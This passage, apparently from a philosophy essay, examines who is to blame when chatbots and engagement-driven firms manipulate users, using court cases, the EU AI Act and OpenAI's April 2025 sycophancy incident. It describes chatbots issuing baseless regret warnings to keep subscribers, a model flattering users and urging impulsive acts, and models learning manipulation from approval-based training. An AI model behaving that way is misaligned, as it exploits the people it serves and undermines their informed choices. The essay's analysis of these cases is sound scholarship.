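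People can also get angry while they are being manipulated, as some of those who kept writing to the companion Jessie apparently did. They may have been arguing with it as they would with a participant, or just trying to make it stop.

None of these results shows that resentment of machines is fitting. "Blame" on a questionnaire can mean that the machine caused the harm, that it worked badly, or that it deserves resentment, and participants may not have decided which they mean. Clearer answers would not show that resentment is fitting either. If people blame an AI system more when they think it has a mind, their blame is only as well founded as that belief, and a designer can encourage the belief by giving the system a name and a warm voice.

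Resentment of machines could be mistaken even if it became as common as resentment of people. Strawson held that our commitment to the reactive attitudes as a whole neither has nor needs an external justification, which might seem to rule out this criticism. But he exempts only the general framework from review. People revise particular reactions within it all the time, when they accept an excuse or an exemption. A man who resents his neighbour for ignoring him will usually stop when he learns that she is deaf. The woman's resentment of the chatbot can be corrected in the same way, because it implies that the chatbot disregarded her, and neither her resentment nor that of a majority of survey participants can make that true.

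## Vice in firms that maximise engagement

The woman who kept her subscription might decide that she resents the company rather than its chatbot. She might even learn that none of the people who run the company ever wanted to mislead her, and still think it holds its customers in contempt. She would then be attributing a character to the company itself.

People often attribute virtues and vices to groups. Baddorf and McKay (2024), in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, mention Enron's greed and the bravery of the Eighty-Second Airborne. Such remarks could be shorthand for claims about individuals. If they are about the group itself, a firm with a vice must have some lasting feature that resembles a person's vice closely enough to be called one.

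### Where a firm's character might be

The simplest view is that a group's vice is the sum of its members' vices, so a firm is greedy if most of its people are. This summative view does not require a group mind, but Baddorf and McKay cite a counterexample from Lahroodi, a church committee that is closed-minded because of social pressures even though all its members are open-minded. Each member might be happy to discuss a new hymn book, for example, but assume that suggesting one would upset the others.

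Other philosophers look to a group's procedures. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure, roughly an organisation chart together with rules about what counts as a corporate decision. This structure turns the acts of individual people into acts of the corporation. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), emphasise that a group's judgements can come apart from its members' judgements. Suppose three managers vote on a new home page for a news app:

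| Manager | Does the new page inform readers less? | Should we reject any page that informs readers less? | Should we reject the new page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. One vote like this shows only that the group is inconsistent. The group would have something more like a vice if it kept deciding this way and never compared its decisions with its principles.

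On Miranda Fricker's more demanding view, as Baddorf and McKay describe it, a group has a virtue only if its members jointly commit to it. If a jury reaches a fair verdict because its members' biases happen to cancel out, Fricker would deny that the jury is virtuous, since no good motive or skill produced the verdict. Baddorf and McKay agree if the biases cancelled out by luck. But they think there is a collective virtue if the legal system reliably selects juries whose biases cancel out, though it may belong to the legal system rather than the jury.

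On their own view, imitationism, a group has a vice if it has a reasonably broad and stable disposition that imitates an individual's vice in function and intentional content. "Intentional" here means being about something, as a government's official stance on immigration is about immigration. It doesn't imply that the group's members intend anything.

Baddorf and McKay take their main example of a vice from Kendy Hess. The employees of a company called ACME all care about the environment. One department proposes a production line, and others modify the plan to cut costs, move materials more easily or protect workers. Each change is sensible, but the finished line pollutes a river. Baddorf and McKay think ACME is careless because its way of making decisions does not account for environmental effects that are not obvious. A company can have this vice without causing frequent disasters, just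 as most careless drivers get home safely on any given trip.

Sean Cordell thinks that groups have only good and bad structural features, which we should not call virtues and vices. Baddorf and McKay reply that people admire and disdain groups, and are horrified to discover that they belong to a bad one, but don't react this way to a mere feature with bad effects. This reply is suggestive but not decisive, because someone who learns that her employer has poisoned a river may be horrified by what she has helped to do, whatever she thinks of the company's character.

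### A team of decent people

Asha, Bruno and Carla have a rule for their news app. They test each new page on some of its readers for two weeks, then adopt whichever version kept people reading longest. Bruno designs the pages and likes to state the news plainly. Asha runs the tests honestly. Carla adopts the winners because she doesn't want to impose her own taste on a million people. When two versions tie, they choose the more informative one.

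Two versions of a page rarely tie on engagement. "The rail strike is over" loses to "Is the rail strike over?" because readers of the first version learn the answer and leave. After two years, the app is mostly questions. Asha has suggested testing what readers learn, and everyone liked the idea, but the study would take three months and the team makes its decisions every two weeks.

On the summative view, little is wrong here. Perhaps all three are slightly complacent, since they could have noticed what was happening to their app. But if they left and equally decent people inherited the rule, the new team would make the same choices. The tendency therefore seems to belong to the rule, the two-week deadline and the absence of any other measure, as French's view would imply.

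The joint-commitment view is harder to apply, because the team committed itself to a measure of reading time, not to keeping readers ignorant. A defender could say that adopting a measure without asking what it leaves out is a joint failing. This may be true of the people who chose the measure, but their successors inherited it. Baddorf and McKay also describe a reversed version of ACME, in which most employees don't care about the environment but carefully follow a company policy of checking for environmental damage and correcting it. They think this company is virtuous, though its employees never committed themselves to caring for the environment.

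Imitationism gives the most plausible verdict on the news app. The disposition is broad, because it affects stories on every subject, and stable, because it survives a change of staff. It also leads the firm to act as an editor would if she didn't care whether her readers learned anything.

However, the rule concerns minutes, not what readers understand, so the firm's lack of concern for their understanding could be a mere absence, like that of the shopkeeper's thermostat. Now suppose that Asha finds time for her study. It shows that readers of the question pages know less about the news, but the company files her report and keeps the rule. The company now has the information in a form its procedures could use, and it decides on another basis. This is functional disregard, which is easier to establish in a firm than in a chatbot because some people in the firm understand the report.

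But somebody also decided to file it. Stronger evidence that a firm disregards its users also makes it more likely that some individual in the firm does, so cases where only the firm has the vice may be less common than the philosophical examples suggest.

"Indifferent" describes the original team's firm better than "manipulative". The firm satisfies Klenk's definition, but unlike a manipulative person, the team isn't looking for other people's weak moments, though its tests might reveal them. Suppose a test shows that people read longest after an alert at two in the morning, because those who are awake then tend to be anxious. If the team adopts the alert just because it won, the firm exploits readers' anxiety without having looked for it. If the firm then hires a psychologist to find out when else its readers are anxious, it has become manipulative, though each step may seem small to the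 people who take it.

### Designing for attention

Some evidence suggests that real firms have been worse than the decent team. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said in 2017 that its makers knew they were creating something that would "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Parker said they were asking how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. The company he describes sounds more like the psychologist's employer than Asha's. But Klenk warns that such an intention, whether Parker's or "the company's", is only tenuously connected to a particular influence on a particular user. Parker's remark is also evidence about the founders, and it bears on the firm's present character only if the question they asked still shapes its decisions.

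Klenk applies the same reasoning to subscriptions that are hard to cancel, whose design has the function of locking customers in whether or not anybody intended it. The US Federal Trade Commission made a worse accusation against Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and knowingly made it difficult for them to cancel.

The word "knowingly" matters because a decent team could build a maze without realising it. One designer adds a page reminding members of their benefits, another adds a cheaper plan, and each addition passes its test because fewer people leave. These tests can't distinguish a member who changed her mind from one who got lost. A complaint from someone who thought she had cancelled would show that some members were getting lost. If the firm received thousands of these complaints and kept the maze because more members left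 under a simpler process, it would be hard to call the firm merely careless.

### What a jury found

The fullest public evidence comes from lawsuits over addictive design. In the first to reach trial, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features such as autoplay and recommendation algorithms for her depression and severe body dysmorphia.

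On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

On Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to the question of whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors. They gave the same answer to the same question on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Jurors could answer yes if they thought the company had negligently failed to find out, so their answer was weaker than the finding Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, that the companies knew their design was dangerous.

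Beyond negligence, the jurors found on *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* that there was clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". They didn't have to say which. In California, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so they need not have believed that anyone wanted to hurt K.G.M. The law also generally attributes malice to a corporation only through an officer, director or managing agent, so the finding against Meta and YouTube is not one of purely structural vice. ACME might escape punitive damages under this rule, since nobody there knowingly disregarded anything.

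The evidence included something like Asha's report. According to Duffy, Meta's documents showed that it allowed "beauty" filters, which alter a user's appearance, although employees and 18 experts had raised concerns that the filters could be harmful. According to another document, which The Free Press Journal quotes, the company had to bring users in as tweens to "win big with teens". The jury saw these documents but made no separate finding about them. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s difficult childhood for her problems, and both companies pointed to the safety features they had introduced.

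The verdict also concerns danger, which is different from manipulation. A firm that sells ladders with loose rungs disregards its customers' safety without manipulating them, and a safe app might still keep people watching by means that reveal nothing to them. So the jury's answers support the charge that Meta and YouTube were at fault over their users' safety more directly than they support a charge of manipulativeness.

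The trial judge refused in early June to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed within days of Meta, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, by attacking the design of the platforms instead of particular posts. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, the court did not allow Meta to rely on Section 230 at trial, and Meta raised it again after the verdict.

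### Settlements and the remaining cases

A New Mexico jury also found Meta liable in March over child safety, and the state's judgments in that case now total $942 million, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*. The court ordered age verification and time limits. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement* reports that Meta is challenging these judgments.

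Most of the other prominent cases have ended without a finding. In August, Meta settled with 47 states a few days into a federal trial in Oakland (Ortutay 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Other reports put the total as high as $18 billion, partly, it seems, because Texas made a separate deal. The judge has approved the agreement with the 29 states in the federal case (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The states had alleged that Meta's own research linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image among young people, and that the company hid or played down these risks. Meta still denies wrongdoing, and the settlement leaves the allegations unproved.

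A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, was due to begin in November, but all four defendants settled first. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was the last to settle. In Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), the child safety campaigner Sarah Gardner suggests that Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. People close to Meta said it settled because doing so made business sense, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). A settlement is weak evidence of a firm's character, because an innocent firm might also pay to avoid legal fees and a hostile jury.

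Thousands of school districts are also suing. On 20 November, CNA's *YouTube nears $3 billion settlement with US school districts over addiction claims* relayed a report that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion. The deal isn't final, and the companies deny the claims. The next federal school case, from Tucson, is due to go to trial against Meta, TikTok and Snap in February 2027.

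### Competition, culprits and value to users

A sceptic may say that firms have no character because competition decides what they do. If Carla's app informed its readers and let them go, a rival would ask them whether the strike was over, and her investors would replace her. A research letter described in Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* gives some evidence of how strong this pressure could be. It used the phone activity of 1,803 young Android users, who spent only about a fifth of their social media time on Meta's apps. A two-hour daily limit on those apps would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers, compared with 63.1% for a limit covering all five platforms in the study. Two of the researchers have been expert witnesses in the litigation, but Meta makes the same point. $5 billion of its payment to the states depends on the states reaching similar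 settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

A vice may be common because of competition and still be a vice. A man who flatters his boss because everyone else in the office does is still a flatterer, though we may judge him less harshly, depending on how much choice he has. The companion app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, which shows that a firm can do without them, but the public benefit corporation that runs it may not face the same pressure from investors as other firms. Competition is a better excuse for a start-up that will close next month than for Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

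Another worry is that talk of corporate vice protects individuals. An executive who overruled 18 experts would probably prefer to hear that the company's culture had failed. This is a good reason to look beyond the firm, but blaming a firm does not require excusing its managers. One can still ask who knew the rule's effects and had the power to change it. In the news app, this might be Carla once she has read Asha's report, while in ACME it might be nobody. Looking only for individuals is also risky, because the company could dismiss Carla, announce that it had dealt with the problem, and keep the rule. In the actual litigation, settlements seem a bigger obstacle to identifying culprits than philosophical talk of vice, because they spare executives from testifying and keep documents out of public view.

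The sceptic's best point is that people may spend a long time on something because it is good. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, testified that his children use it for hours a day and that he believes it is good for them. Many teachers use YouTube in class. A girl who watches chemistry lectures all afternoon is not obviously a victim. A firm that measures viewing time because it sincerely believes it is a sign of value resembles the hospital that wanted its patients to understand their treatments.

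Goodrow's sincerity is evidence about Goodrow rather than the firm. To learn about the firm, we would have to see what it does when more viewing time doesn't bring users more value. K.G.M., for example, described feeling compelled to sneak out of work to scroll. If a firm asked people which hours they regretted and dropped the features responsible, even when this reduced viewing time, it would have a good claim to be pursuing value. Meta's promise to interrupt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling is much weaker evidence of this, because Meta made it as part of an agreement to end a trial.

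## How blame passes to developers and deployers

The companies in the social media trials ran the products they had built. The woman who kept her subscription may find it harder to know whom to blame. Suppose she subscribes to a magazine whose publisher handles cancellations with a chatbot trained by a software firm. If it doesn't make sense to resent the chatbot, she can resent the two companies instead, but each can blame the other.

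### Tracing the fault back

One can trace the fault to people as follows:

1. The chatbot's warning manipulates her, but the chatbot has no culpable attitude.
2. It gives the warning because people chose what to reward in training, what to test and when to release it.
3. In making these choices, some of them disregarded how it would influence subscribers.
4. So the relevant disregard is theirs, and so is the fault.

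If Iago had built the mechanical parrot to say that Desdemona was unfaithful, we would look for malice in Iago rather than the parrot. The argument also helps defenders of manipulator-centred explanations, who can admit that the chatbot has no mind and still find the manipulator's attitude in the people who developed or deployed it.

But Iago would know what his parrot was going to say and to whom, whereas a developer usually chooses a reward, and training determines what the model says. The third step therefore doesn't follow from the second and needs evidence in each case.

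"Disregard" is also ambiguous here. It could mean that a developer doesn't care whether subscribers see their reasons, which is the attitude Klenk attributes to manipulators, or that a developer never checks whether the chatbot is safe. The second developer is also at fault, perhaps in the way that someone who sells ladders with loose rungs is, but carelessness about safety is not the attitude that is supposed to make manipulation wrong.

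### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

The argument seems to fail if the developers could not have known what their system would do. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this is normal for machines that learn. Their manufacturers and operators can't in principle predict what they will do, and so can't be morally responsible or liable for it. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Matthias cites, among other work, a study of a program that learned to filter web documents for individual users, a simple forerunner of the recommender that chose Lena's video.

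Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody can say precisely why a generative system picks one word over another. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes him to show why such systems may not fit the usual legal analysis of defective designs.

However, people can foresee a kind of behaviour without foreseeing any particular instance of it. A landlord who pays his agent only for keeping tenants can predict that the agent will sometimes exaggerate, even if he can't predict what the agent will say to any of them. People can also foresee an effect without understanding its cause. Drug companies, for example, often learn that a medicine makes people drowsy long before they know why. Williams and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on simulated users' approval had produced manipulation,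 which makes it harder for anyone who trains models on users' ratings to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

Developers must plausibly test a system in proportion to the harm it could do, monitor it after release, and be able to withdraw it. This standard is more plausible than blaming them simply for releasing something they knew they could not predict. That could make every release of a learning system reckless, though new medicines carry unknown risks too. If developers do monitor the system, they will learn to expect behaviour that surprised them at first. Matthias's responsibility gap is therefore widest for the first people a system manipulates, and it narrows as complaints arrive.

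Another reply is that someone can be responsible in other ways without being culpable. If a gentle dog bites a visitor for the first time, its owner may have done nothing blameworthy, but she should still apologise, pay for the stitches and keep the dog on a lead. A software firm could likewise owe the woman an explanation and a refund, and owe its other subscribers a fix. This seems right, but if the firm apologised, it would not be for disregarding her.

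So a gap in blame remains when developers tested carefully and the behaviour was new. A manipulator-centred explanation implies that the woman has suffered a misfortune rather than a wrong, which may be correct. But if the publisher learns that she paid because of a baseless warning and keeps her money, it commits a fault of its own, even if nobody could have predicted the behaviour.

### Four developers

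Suppose four developers each sell a chatbot that gives the same warning.

Ines rewards her chatbot whenever it makes a subscriber doubt their decision to leave. She intends the manipulation and uses the chatbot as an instrument, as she might use a letter.

Karl only wants to handle cancellations cheaply. He knows from trial logs that his chatbot warns nearly every customer, without any evidence, that they will regret cancelling. He doesn't aim at this, but he releases the chatbot anyway because fixing it would take a month. On Noggle's 1996 account, Karl does not seem to be manipulating anyone, since he is not trying to lead anyone astray, but his customers still receive the unfounded warnings. If he later leaves the warning in place because it brings in money, he differs little from Ines.

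A tester tells Rhona that her chatbot gets pushy with people who want to leave. She realises that it may be misleading them, but releases it on schedule without looking into it. This is reckless. If she also aims to keep subscribers, her conduct resembles the combination of intent and recklessness that Baron thinks is enough for manipulation. But testers raise many worries, and a developer who overrides one isn't always reckless. Her fault depends on how serious and clear the warning was, and on how easily she could have checked it.

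It never occurs to Nick to test what his chatbot says to people who are leaving. He is negligent if a competent developer would have tested this. But what he should have tested for depends partly on what manipulation is. Klenk points out that designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for different things and build different systems than designers who think of it as social pressure. Nick might label every message as computer-generated so that nothing is hidden, and his chatbot could still warn people, without evidence, that they will regret leaving.

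Nick is the hardest of the four to fit into a manipulator-centred explanation. Failing to think of someone can show a lack of concern for her, as when a man forgets his wife's birthday every year. But it can also happen because a person is overworked or new to the job. We can blame Nick without supposing that he regards subscribers the way Ines does.

### A publisher that wants to keep its customers

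Now suppose the software firm sells a general-purpose model, and the publisher adds an instruction that subscribers can't see: "Try to keep customers who want to cancel." The model follows it by warning subscribers about regret. The warning would not have appeared if the publisher had not set that goal, or if the firm had trained the model to pursue such goals honestly.

The two companies know and control different things. The publisher chose to intervene when people are leaving, and it receives their complaints, but it can't retrain the model. The software firm can't read every customer's instructions in advance, but it can test how its model behaves when given this kind of goal. It could do this as Akbulut and colleagues did, by giving a model a covert goal and counting the tactics it uses.

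If the publisher had instructed the model to "tell them they will regret it", the publisher would have intended the manipulation. The firm might still be at fault for selling a model that complies, especially if it knew that other customers were giving similar instructions. If the publisher had asked the model only to mention a cheaper plan, and the model had added the claim about regret without being told to, the firm would bear most of the fault until complaints began to reach the publisher.

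The vague instruction falls between these cases and probably resembles what many businesses would write. If each company assumed that the other had tested for manipulation, both are negligent. A contract that makes the publisher responsible for how it uses the model can settle who pays, but it doesn't excuse the firm's failure to test.

Courts have to divide damages between companies, as the Los Angeles jury did between Meta and YouTube, but blaming one company more does not require blaming the other less. If two guards leave a gate unlocked because each expects the other to check it, neither is only half as negligent as a guard who works alone.

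### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI both trains ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it was developer and deployer when it updated the GPT-4o model in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

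The problem began with the reward signals, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, as did each change to ACME's production line. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed the update's focus on short-term feedback.

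Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A few worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec tells models to avoid it, but its release process included no test for it.

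OpenAI then considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because trial users had liked it. OpenAI calls that decision "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings look good.

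The published record supports a charge of negligence. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk, had told its models to avoid it, and had added a reward that can favour agreeable answers, yet it did not test for sycophancy before the release. Nothing in the record shows that anyone intended the flattery or was practically certain it would occur.

Recklessness is harder to rule out. OpenAI debated the testers' concerns and went ahead, which seems similar to what Rhona did. But her tester told her what the problem was, whereas OpenAI's testers reported a vague unease about style. Showing recklessness would require evidence that the people who approved the release connected this unease with the earlier discussions of sycophancy and saw that the risk was serious. They may have done, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its reports, and a company describing its own mistake has reasons to choose its words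 carefully. Internal messages could change this conclusion. A developer who now added the same signal without testing for sycophancy would have less excuse, because OpenAI has published what happened.

The case also shows that a developer can be at fault for how a model behaves without being a manipulator. The updated model told people what they liked to hear, whether or not it helped them see their reasons, so it was probably indifferent in Klenk's functional sense. But OpenAI says that it wants ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. If this is sincere, the company's fault was to trust a poor measure, like the hospital that used viewing time to measure understanding. The quick reversal is some evidence that the company cared about more than the measure, though a sceptic can reply that it also protected the company's reputation.

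### Objective or effect in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have to decide what to do when nobody intends a system's manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if a technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

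"Purposefully" suggests that someone must intend to manipulate, but "effect" suggests that intent isn't required. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 largely resolve this by attributing the purpose to the technique rather than to a person. Under them, a system can fall under the ban because it learned manipulative techniques in training, for example because human raters rewarded them, even if its provider never intended this. The Act's preamble adds that no one has to intend the significant harm, though it makes some allowance for distortions caused by outside factors that the provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee or control.

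Under this rule Ines and Nick might both break the law with the same chatbot, but probably neither does, because the rule requires significant harm and an unwanted magazine is not a significant harm. A companion app that isolated a suicidal user would be more likely to break it. The manipulator's attitude matters again when a regulator sets the fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, because the Act lists whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among the things to consider. This is close to the permissibility objection, on which a person's state of mind affects how much we should blame him rather than whether he acted wrongly.

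### What courts have decided about chatbots

In the United States, most of the argument is happening in lawsuits. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, mentions a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had come to believe he was in love with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company did not alert her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the whole case. According to National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific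 features of its design. The court let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

These rulings concerned what Garcia could try to prove. She never had to prove it, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, on terms that were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its founders had returned to Google two years earlier. A chatbot's designers may therefore have left the company by the time someone tries to find out what they were thinking.

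No court has ruled on what happened in *Raine v. OpenAI* either. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and blames his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer replies that Adam used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

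The legal defense of unforeseeable use is Matthias's argument applied to the user's actions instead of the machine's. OpenAI wrote in its report on the GPT-4o update that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so the company could foresee such use from May 2025 at the latest. But Adam died that April, before the update, and the report doesn't establish what OpenAI should have foreseen earlier.

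In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined *Raine* with eleven other cases for management by one court. The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused the cases until a coordination judge was assigned and did not rule on whether the allegations are true. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent through its memory of intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy and persistent prolonging of conversations. If the plaintiffs proved that OpenAI chose these features to create dependence, its fault would be closer to Ines's than to Nick's.

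Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April, in another procedural ruling, a federal judge let a lawsuit against OpenAI continue alongside a related one in a state court. The lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions.

The newest suits are further from a decision. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI says that it has introduced protections for young users and continues to improve them. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described the company's conduct as a "reckless pursuit of profit", but no court has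 found OpenAI reckless in these suits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues in three Florida cases about a mass shooting that ChatGPT isn't a product. In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims.

### Liability without fault

Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because American law often holds sellers strictly liable for defective products. A seller may have to pay for the harm a defect causes even if it took all reasonable care. In practice, this answers the part of Matthias's argument about prediction, because a company can be liable for behaviour it did not predict. Courts may still ask whether the company could have foreseen how people would use the product.

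FIRE worries that broad liability would lead developers to stop their chatbots giving useful information. It cites a case from 1988 in which two people became dangerously ill after relying on a mistaken guide to mushrooms. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because the threat of such suits could discourage people from sharing ideas. This is a good argument about chatbots that get a fact wrong. It is weaker against complaints about manipulation, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can learn what keeps a lonely user engaged. FIRE itself accepts that companion chatbots may raise different issues from chatbots that supply information.

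If a defective chatbot harmed someone, strict liability applies whether its developer was Ines or Nick. The developer's attitude still matters in practice, because plaintiffs usually claim negligence as well and may ask for punitive damages, which in the Los Angeles trial depended on malice, oppression or fraud.

The idea of a defect may also bring back something like the manipulator's attitude. A court can test whether a ladder's rung holds weight, but to call a chatbot's warning defective, it needs a view about how chatbots should influence people. One natural standard is that a chatbot should tell a subscriber things because they bear on her decision, not because they keep her paying. Klenk's manipulators lack this aim. A court could apply the standard without asking whether anyone at the software firm had the aim, but it would then be judging the design rather than a manipulator.

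Strict liability also leaves part of the target's complaint unaddressed. Suppose a court orders the firm to compensate a family because its chatbot was defective. The parents may still want to know whether someone read a tester's warning about children like theirs and decided it could wait. If so, the parents have been wronged in a way the award does not cover, and they might reasonably reject an apology for the defect alone.
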